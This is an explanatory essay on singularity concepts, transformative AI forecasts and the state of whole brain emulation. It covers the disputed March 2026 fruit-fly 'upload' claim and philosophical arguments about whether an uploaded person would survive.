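# Mind uploading, brain emulation and superintelligence: what each would mean for an ordinary human life

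## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes human life so much that past experience is no longer a guide. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it more loosely as an event or phase that radically changes human civilization. People who talk about a singularity usually mean some mixture of three developments. One is mind uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer with the aim that the person lives on there. Another is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas of interest. The third is change so fast or abrupt that it breaks with everything people have known. Someone could live to see one of these without the other two, and each would affect that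 person's life differently.

### Where the word came from

In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (quoted in Sandberg, 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism for such progress, arguing that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

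The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that people's models of the future would fail at that point. He saw several possible routes, including computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The word had two meanings almost from the start. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect essential, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

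Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, returned the emphasis to speed in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which dated the event to 2045. He argued that information technology grows exponentially and predictably. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his estimate that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of technological advance instead of one hundred. The date is less certain than its precision suggests. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs it as largely an extrapolation from computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt human society. A reader can accept the hardware trend but reject the guess, and therefore the date.

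### Three claims that share a name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger version.

The school of accelerating change, which includes Kurzweil, argues that people underestimate future change because they expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much of it as past decades did. Technology helps to produce more technology, so the pace rises. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

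An intelligence explosion is a proposed feedback loop between intelligence and technology. Human intelligence has always been the source of technology, and if technology begins to improve intelligence, the improved minds can make further improvements. The strong version of the claim requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one other of similar size. If each led to 0.9 others, there would be about ten improvements in all, including the first, before the process died out. If each led to 1.1 others, the process would keep growing until it reached some physical limit.

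A third school, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, holds that minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody with only human intelligence could predict that future at all.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives well before then, the prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it requires guessing what superhuman minds would do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress would have outpaced Moore's law.

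Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the word in the literature, though he also took these three as the main groupings. Some of the others hardly resemble them. On one reading the singularity is the point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is nearly the reverse of a runaway. On another, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. Few people, if any, believe the second of these, but it has caused a lot of confusion, and a simple equation shows where it comes from. Let X stand for the stock of knowledge and suppose that it grows at the rate

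X′ = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, which is fast but finite at every date. If φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity within a finite time. Sandberg treats that infinity as a sign that the equation has stopped applying, much as infinities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories. Critics who dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical can become infinite are attacking a claim that almost nobody makes.

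Three invented worlds show how far the main claims can come apart.

In one hypothetical world, engineers halve the cost of computing every two years, then every eighteen months, then every year. People do all the design work, and the plans they publish ten years ahead prove correct. Change accelerates in this world, but there is no intelligence explosion and no unusual limit on prediction.

An intelligence explosion could happen without technological progress speeding up beforehand, and while people could still foresee the broad course of their lives. Technology might advance at a slow, steady pace for fifty years, until a laboratory builds a program that rewrites itself in a month into something far more capable than its makers. The program might only prove theorems, and its makers might know that it will never do anything else.

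Sandberg models the remaining case as what he calls a linear takeover. Suppose human ability stays at 100 on some scale while machine ability starts at 20 and gains 4 points every year, with no acceleration or self-improvement. The machines catch up after twenty years. If nearly all people score between 90 and 110, the machines cross that whole range in five years. This looks like a sudden leap because people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. If Vinge is right that lesser minds cannot foresee what greater ones will do, then prediction fails in this scenario even though the other two claims are false.

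Long records of economic output or computing costs, such as those Kurzweil charts, can help show whether change is accelerating. But Sandberg points out that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction.

### Transformative AI

Because "singularity" has so many meanings, some researchers prefer a term that describes only the size of AI's effect. Karnofsky (2016) introduced one such term, "transformative AI", in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know where its money could matter most. He defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

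That leaves much to judgement, and Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. An AI system counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
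- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

None of the conditions requires consciousness, emotion or even all-round competence. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify even if it failed at many things a child can do. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, uses "superintelligence" to describe what an AI can do and "transformative AI" to describe its effect on the world. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some people apply "transformative AI" to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Karnofsky uses the term for larger changes, and his sense is the one that matters for a discussion of radical futures.

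A capability can also exist for years before it affects society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when firms use it widely, and when it measurably affects things such as productivity and jobs. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could therefore both be right.

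### A technology, a level of ability and a pattern over time

Brain emulation, superintelligence and sudden change are different kinds of thing, though discussions of the singularity often treat them as rival forecasts or as stages of a single one. Whole brain emulation is a technology, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its inner workings. Superintelligence is a level of ability, regardless of how it is reached. Sudden change is a pattern over time that could have many different causes.

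Suppose a company emulates the brain of a tax clerk. If the emulation runs at ordinary speed, it is only as clever as the clerk. If the first one costs as much as an aircraft carrier and the price falls over sixty years, the change isn't sudden either. A superintelligent program need not have copied anything from a human brain. An abrupt change could also come from something other than emulation or superintelligence. Karnofsky lists very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing among the other developments that might transform the world.

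An emulation might run a thousand times faster than the clerk's own brain, but it is not obvious whether speed alone would make it superintelligent. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it counted as superintelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog.

The three can cause one another. Sandberg concludes from his review of growth models that if skilled minds became cheap to copy, extremely rapid growth would probably follow. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky makes a similar argument about automated scientists, whose work might bring within ten years the progress that people would expect from the next 100,000. Both arguments describe what would happen if the technology existed and was cheap, and neither is by itself a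 reason to expect the technology.

### Five questions about one life

Comparisons with the industrial revolution describe whole civilizations. A person living through a change that large will have other questions, and five cover most of them.

Does the person survive, and for how long? The answer depends on disasters, on better medicine and, in the case of uploading, on whether it counts as survival at all, which people dispute. What do they live on? Most adults today live by selling their work or depend on somebody who does, so a fall in the value of human work would affect nearly every household. Whom do they live among? Family and neighbours might remain, but copied minds or machines could come to outnumber them. What say do they have? Their influence comes partly from voting and partly from the bargaining power of an employee who can refuse to work. Finally, what is left for them to do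 if a machine can do most things better?

A scenario can turn out well on some of these questions and badly on others, so a single verdict on whether it is "good" leaves out a lot. A person might live comfortably to 150 but have no influence over anything, or still be able to vote after losing their income.

It helps to ask the questions about particular people, such as an employee who is 40 in 2026, lives on a salary, pays into a pension fund, and has a child of eight and a parent of 75. The family is invented, and it is lucky to have a pension fund, since many workers in the world have none. Each member stands to gain and lose different things. The employee has perhaps 27 years of work ahead, and savings whose value depends on what companies and governments can pay out decades from now. The child has yet to choose an education, and nobody can say with confidence which skills employers will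 want. The parent's main concerns are health, care and company over the next ten or fifteen years.

Published forecasts suggest when each of them might meet a radical change. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction platform, was that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level AI across most kinds of work, would arrive in about 2033. The platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

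| Year | What the date refers to | Employee | Child | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Latest date that would not surprise Vinge | 44 | 12 | 79 |
| 2033 | Metaculus median for general AI, in Sarma and colleagues | 47 | 15 | 82 |
| 2045 | Kurzweil's date in *The Singularity Is Near* | 59 | 27 | 94 |
| 2047 | Researchers' median for machines better at every task, in Sarma and colleagues | 61 | 29 | 96 |
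| 2116 | Researchers' median for full automation of labour, in Sarma and colleagues | 130 | 98 | 165 |

These dates do not form a timetable. The last two come from one survey and are 69 years apart, although machines that beat people at every task would seem able to do every job. Some of the gap may reflect the time it takes to adopt a technology, but Sarma and colleagues also count it as evidence that question wording strongly affects the answers. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

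The delay between a capability and its effects could matter as much to the family as the date of the capability. According to Sarma and colleagues, sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. A similar lag after 2033 would put the main economic effects between 2053 and 2073, when the employee would be 67 to 87 and probably retired, and the child would be 35 to 55 and in mid-career. The lag might be much shorter this time, since software spreads over existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In that case the employee would still depend on a salary when the effects arrived.

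## How a brain could be emulated and how far the work has got

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. But researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and in March 2026 a company claimed to have "uploaded" a fly. Judging such a claim requires knowing how an emulation differs from a good imitation.

### Emulation and simulation

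Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the field, drew the distinction in a few lines of mathematics. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its output. One rule, f, takes the system from each state to the next, and another, g, turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces nearly the same output from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, apart from how the two systems label their states.

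No brain model is likely to pass this test exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the brain can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict standard, under which errors in the model need only be smaller than the random noise in the brain. An emulated person might then order soup when the original would have ordered salad, but would still do only things the original might have done.

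*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Suppose the 75-year-old parent in our invented family has kept a diary for fifty years. The model might write convincingly in the parent's style and repeat the parent's opinions. But if the grandchild asks about a childhood holiday that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory in its copy of the parent's brain, or report that there is none. The two differ because a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to specify its author's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

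Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web edition of the report, also list what a model needs before it counts as a "minimal brain emulation":

- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate map of the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
- It distinguishes between different types of cell.
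- It represents each neuron at least as a "point neuron", which adds up incoming signals and fires when they pass a threshold.
- It runs in time steps fine enough to capture single firings, or spikes.

A model can meet all five conditions and still predict the brain's behaviour badly, because they concern how it works and not how accurate it is. They also don't require it to be able to learn. Schons, who led the project behind the report, sets stricter requirements in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks a viable emulation must also include hormones and similar systems, some cells other than neurons, and changes in the wiring that result from activity. Without those changes in wiring, a person living on as an emulation might remember their wedding but not a conversation from the previous day.

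### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. Inserted electrodes can detect individual electrical spikes, but they sample only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Researchers can also alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This technique, calcium imaging, has recorded about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain, but it is usually too slow to show single spikes. Researchers use some of the recordings to adjust their model and keep others back to test its predictions.

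Doing this for a whole human brain is far out of reach. Schons assumes 200 readings a second from every neuron, or 17.2 trillion a second for a person. The best optical recordings take about 20 readings a second from each of a million cells. That is 20 million a second, about 860,000 times fewer than Schons's figure. These recordings also require genetic changes and surgery that few doctors would consider for a healthy patient. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

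Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. After death, technicians treat the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. Anyone emulated this way would survive only if the copy counts as them.

An electron microscope then photographs every section. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 points, and a human brain is at least a million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a map of a human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage, or 2 to 2.8 billion one-terabyte drives. The web edition gives half that, possibly because it assumes one byte per point instead of two. Recent compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would reduce the larger estimate to 16 to 22 million drives.

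Electron microscope images are grey and show little about which molecules are present. Expansion microscopy avoids this problem by swelling the tissue up to twenty times with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies. An ordinary light microscope can then pick out synapses, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins.

Software next follows each neuron from one image to another. It sometimes splits a neuron into pieces or joins two separate neurons, and people have to correct these mistakes. According to Schons, the corrections take 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, correcting the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take 1.4 million people a full working year. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces the human work about eightyfold, but that would still leave about 17,500 person-years.

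The finished map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect. It doesn't directly show how strong a connection is or how quickly it acts, and researchers often have to infer whether it excites or quiets the next cell. They estimate these properties from recordings, molecular labels, or what they know about similar cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in worms and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on wiring alone, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

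A computer can then run the model. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible model neurons would take about 20 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI systems. A human brain would take about 20,000, which would spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating. Some large data centres already have that many. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

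Finally, the model needs a body, either a robot or a virtual one. Light, sound and touch have to activate the right sensory neurons, and the neurons that control movement have to move the body. Connecting the body also tests the model, since wrong behaviour can reveal missing data. A human emulation would need a way to speak, and perhaps simulated versions of the hormones that reach the brain through the blood.

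### What the 2008 roadmap assumed

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a computer can in principle compute whatever a brain does physically, though they added that the computation might still not be feasible. They also assumed that nobody has to understand the brain as a whole to copy it. A complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment should be enough, just as a mechanic could copy a clock gear by gear without knowing how it keeps time.

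Researchers have made great progress on the database. Since 2008 they have produced complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, where previously they had only the worm's, and they can now collect data from living neurons about a hundred times as fast. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

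The local rules have proved harder to work out, because a map of the parts doesn't reveal them on its own. Researchers still cannot reliably predict from a neuron's structure how it will behave, and they rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal. The roadmap's second assumption may still be right.

### Five animals, from worm to human

No experiment has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any brain at single-cell resolution. According to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, progress on mapping the wiring and modelling the brain varies widely between species.

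| Animal | Neurons | Recording of activity | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half the neurons | About ten complete maps | Crawling towards a chemical source |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way in 2025 | Single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, without resolving every cell | Complete | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
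| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the brain, with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny samples during medical care | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Human scale, with mostly guessed wiring |

The worm still has no emulation forty years after its wiring diagram appeared, partly because a crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons. Many of those neurons also signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and as many as half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, represents 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical source, but no other behaviour.

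Larval zebrafish are transparent, which makes their brains much easier to film. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva over two hours, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the connectome, or wiring map, in 2026. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, but it should produce a very rare record of both activity and wiring from nearly the whole of one brain. A smaller study suggests how much such a record could reveal. Researchers built a very simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, many of them involved in holding the eyes steady. The model correctly predicted the pattern of responses that researchers had recorded in twenty other fish.

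The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Simulations have been much larger. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They gave the neurons detailed electrical properties, but had to derive the wiring from general data about mouse cells and connections, since nobody has a synapse-level map of an entire mouse cortex. The simulation is useful for research, but it doesn't copy any particular mouse.

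The same problem is far worse for people. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the level of synapses, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, which would take about ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it would really have. Computers can therefore simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but nobody knows how to connect them as they are connected in a given person.

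### What a wiring map would cost

Emulating a human brain depends on much cheaper mapping. Schons believes new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.43 per neuron.

| Assumption | Cost per neuron | Mouse map | Human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rate for small animals | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Schons's $100 million mouse | About $1.43 | $100 million | About $123 billion |

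Even the higher rate is optimistic for mammals today, because their neurons are larger and more branched. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, or $70 billion for a mouse. The lower rate depends on software and coloured labels doing almost all the work that people do now. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which would raise the cost of the human map in proportion.

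These sums cover only the wiring. Recording activity and building a working model would add to the cost. Schons estimates that a first human map alone would cost a hundred billion dollars at today's prices for microscopes and storage, yet he suggests that the first complete human emulation might cost tens of billions. The two estimates are consistent only if prices keep falling.

No ordinary family could buy a scan at such prices. Schons expects teams to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would probably be a generic human brain without any one person's memories and personality. It could still change the economy in which the 40-year-old employee earns a living, but it would not preserve the employee or the parent.

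### The fruit fly claim of March 2026

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, while a display of neurons flickers beside it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have made a complete emulation with more than 125,000 neurons. Within days Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

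The company then explained what it had done. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the main components came from earlier published research. They were a model of about 140,000 neurons with roughly 50 million connections, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. Eon's contribution was to join them in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

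1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a handful of neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

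A living fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The system leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands into coordinated leg movements. It also largely lacks learning, hormones, and internal states such as hunger. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. The company acknowledged that the visual activity was somewhat "decorative", since it had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

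Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that most of the lifelike behaviour came from the body model, which already contained routines for walking and grooming. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that such routines can hide errors in the brain model, because they can turn even random signals into something that looks like a step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants developers to compare activity inside the model with activity in living flies.

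Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to adjust the link between the two until the body walked. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot have contained instructions for walking. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might also make Eon's fly walk.

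The comparison with Eon's fly is inexact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to connect the pieces, whereas Eon describes walking controllers trained to imitate real flies and links that its staff set by hand. But in both systems, the walking came from training. To show that the fly's connectome matters, Eon would have to replace it with a random network or a worm's connectome and find that the behaviour gets worse. When The Transmitter's article appeared, Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the connectome mattered.

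One of the critics, Brain Preservation Foundation president Kenneth Hayworth, was an adviser to Eon. He said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him asking for the publication that contained that evidence.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly, and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". Andregg defended the original word, arguing that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replies that this definition makes any model that uses real wiring data a partial upload, including the brain model Eon borrowed, so the word no longer indicates how much remains to be done. Shiu has a stake in the argument because he was the lead author of that brain model and owns equity in Eon. The web edition of the *State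 of Brain Emulation Report*, which he co-authored, discloses the equity.

The brain model covers nearly the whole brain, follows a real connectome and uses spiking point neurons, so it already meets several of the conditions for a minimal emulation. Its clearest shortfall is in cell types, because it leaves out differences in cell shape and most of the variety in how neurons behave. In the original work on feeding, most of the virtual brain was silent. The model also does not copy an individual fly, with whatever that fly had learned.

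A family could face the same difficulty with a supposed upload of a relative. If a company attached a language model to a crude brain emulation, the voice might be fluent and affectionate even if the emulation contributed nothing. The family would need evidence about what was happening inside the system, which a moving conversation wouldn't provide.

### Why a digital twin is not an emulation

Shiu's term "digital twin" usually refers to a model trained on measurements of a system to predict what the system will do. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere described one for part of the mouse's visual cortex. They trained it on recordings from mice watching film clips, and it could predict how neurons would respond to new images. Such a twin can be very accurate without being an emulation, because training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recordings, and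 those numbers need not correspond to the animal's synapses. In the notation used earlier, the twin matches O but not necessarily f.

Models of brain activity predict less accurately when conditions change or the forecast gets longer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model trained on about 1.4 hours of activity from a single larval zebrafish to predict the next images of the brain from earlier ones. On a task that was not in its training data, it predicted the very next moment better than it made longer forecasts. It had no body and no way of turning what the fish saw into brain activity. More data would help, but perhaps slowly. For a comparable worm model, extending reliable forecasts from about 20 seconds to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms instead of 284.

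A digital twin of a human brain would face tighter limits. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a framework in which a twin's accuracy depends on the quality of the measurements behind it, not only on the number of neurons. It describes synapse-level mapping of a whole human brain as far beyond current technical and economic means, and proposes combining detailed images of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and an MRI scan of the individual. Such a twin might help a doctor choose a treatment. But MRI cannot show individual synapses, on which most neuroscientists think memories largely depend, so the twin would be unlikely to have the patient's memories.

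### Which biological details matter

Nobody knows how much of a brain's biology an emulation has to copy. Besides neurons and synapses, it may have to include glial cells, which surround neurons and affect how they work, and gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. It may also need hormones, hundreds of other signalling molecules, and the rules by which synapses strengthen or weaken.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the fly and the zebrafish, simulations that combined very simple neurons with the animal's real wiring reproduced some of the responses of living animals, which suggests that wiring holds much of the necessary information. In the worm, signals often did not follow the wiring, but worms depend unusually heavily on chemical signals outside the synapses, so that result may not fully apply to mammals. The successes in flies and fish involve a few reflexes and simple behaviours,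 and provide little evidence about memory or personality.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can settle which biological details an emulation needs. They propose collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same small animals and testing which details improve a model's predictions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a project might show that a few features of each cell are enough. Schons also considers the possibility that an accurate model of a neuron will require hundreds of different molecular labels. If so, a scan of a human brain made with today's electron microscopes would lack much of the information needed to emulate it, even if the wiring map were complete.

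## Whether an uploaded person would survive

Even a perfect emulation of someone's brain would not settle whether that person had survived. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asks separately whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. An upload might be conscious but still be someone else, as an identical twin is.

The case for survival usually depends on four premises:

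1. A person's mind depends on the functional organisation of their brain, which means the way its parts affect one another and turn sensations into thoughts and actions.
2. A good enough emulation has the same functional organisation.
3. Any system with that organisation is conscious in the same way as the original brain.
4. A person survives if somebody in the future is psychologically continuous with them, meaning that the future person's memories, plans and character developed out of theirs.

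If all four are true, someone who falls asleep before a scan can expect to wake up as the emulation. Philosophers disagree most about consciousness and survival. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Biological theorists think it depends on being alive, or on something else that computers lack.

### Whether a computer can copy the brain's organisation

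Injuries and drugs change what people can think and feel, so minds clearly depend on brains in some way. It is harder to show that only the brain's organisation matters, and not its material. The body replaces much of the brain's matter over the years, and the person survives. But the new matter is the same kind as the old, so this is weak evidence that a person could survive a move to silicon.

Memory may be easier to copy than other parts of the mind if it is stored mostly in the connections between neurons. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope that future technology can revive them. Of the 21 who chose one of the standard answers, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in these connections and in the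 strength of synapses. Many of the respondents work on preserving these connections, so they have a stake in this being true.

Chalmers assumes, without trying to prove it, that a computer can copy everything relevant in the brain. He supposes that each computing element reproduces the inputs and outputs of one neuron, and that the copy includes other cells and smaller structures if they matter. He accepts that such a copy would be impossible if some part of the brain worked in a way that no computer could calculate.

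In *The Cyborg Myth*, Johannes Jaeger, a researcher and philosopher at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, argues that neurons cannot be replaced like the planks of a ship. The essay is based on a talk from February 2026. A shipwright can replace a plank because its shape and function are fixed, but a neuron's function depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it. Researchers decide what counts as that function when they choose what to measure, and Jaeger thinks they can never be sure they have found everything a neuron does.

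Jaeger also thinks that no list of a cell's functions could be complete, even in principle. He draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and on the way a cell makes itself. Proteins called enzymes help to build chains of amino acids. Those chains fold into working proteins, including new enzymes, only if conditions inside the cell, such as its acidity, are right. Other proteins maintain those conditions by controlling what passes through the cell's membrane, and the cell has to make those proteins too. Each process needs the others, and nobody outside the cell sets the rules the way a programmer does for a computer. Jaeger concludes that the rules keep changing from within, so a computer could simulate some of what a cell does, but not everything it might ever do.

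The practical half of this objection has good support. In the worm experiments described earlier, for instance, signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. Rosen's claim about what is impossible in principle remains controversial. An emulation may not need to match every possible future of every cell. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposed standard requires only that its errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. A new medicine can change how someone's neurons behave for years without anyone concluding that the patient has died. Jaeger's objection is strongest against emulations that copy only wiring and spikes, the kind researchers have come closest to building.

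### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's main argument that a faithful copy would be conscious begins with a living patient. A tiny machine attaches itself to one neuron in the patient's brain, learns how the neuron responds to signals and then takes over its job. Other machines do the same until no neurons remain. If every replacement works perfectly, the patient behaves exactly as they would have otherwise, and keeps saying they are conscious. Chalmers sees three things that could happen to the patient's experience during the replacement.

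- It could vanish suddenly when a machine replaces one particular neuron. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that such a small change could have such a large effect. If somebody suggests that the loss happens when a larger part goes, he divides that part into smaller pieces and asks the question again.
- It could fade. Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white, yet still sort red apples from green ones and praise the sunset. They would be badly wrong about their own experience even though their reasoning worked normally.
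- It could stay the same. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible outcome, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious too.

In the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky makes a similar argument. If his thoughts grew dimmer as artificial neurons replaced his own, he might notice and say so. But the artificial neurons would send exactly the same signals as the old ones, so he could not say anything different. This shows that he would never report a change, but doesn't quite rule one out.

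People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist they can still see. However, they bump into furniture and describe things that aren't there, whereas Chalmers's patient would make no such mistakes. The medical cases make fading a little easier to imagine, but they are not close examples of it.

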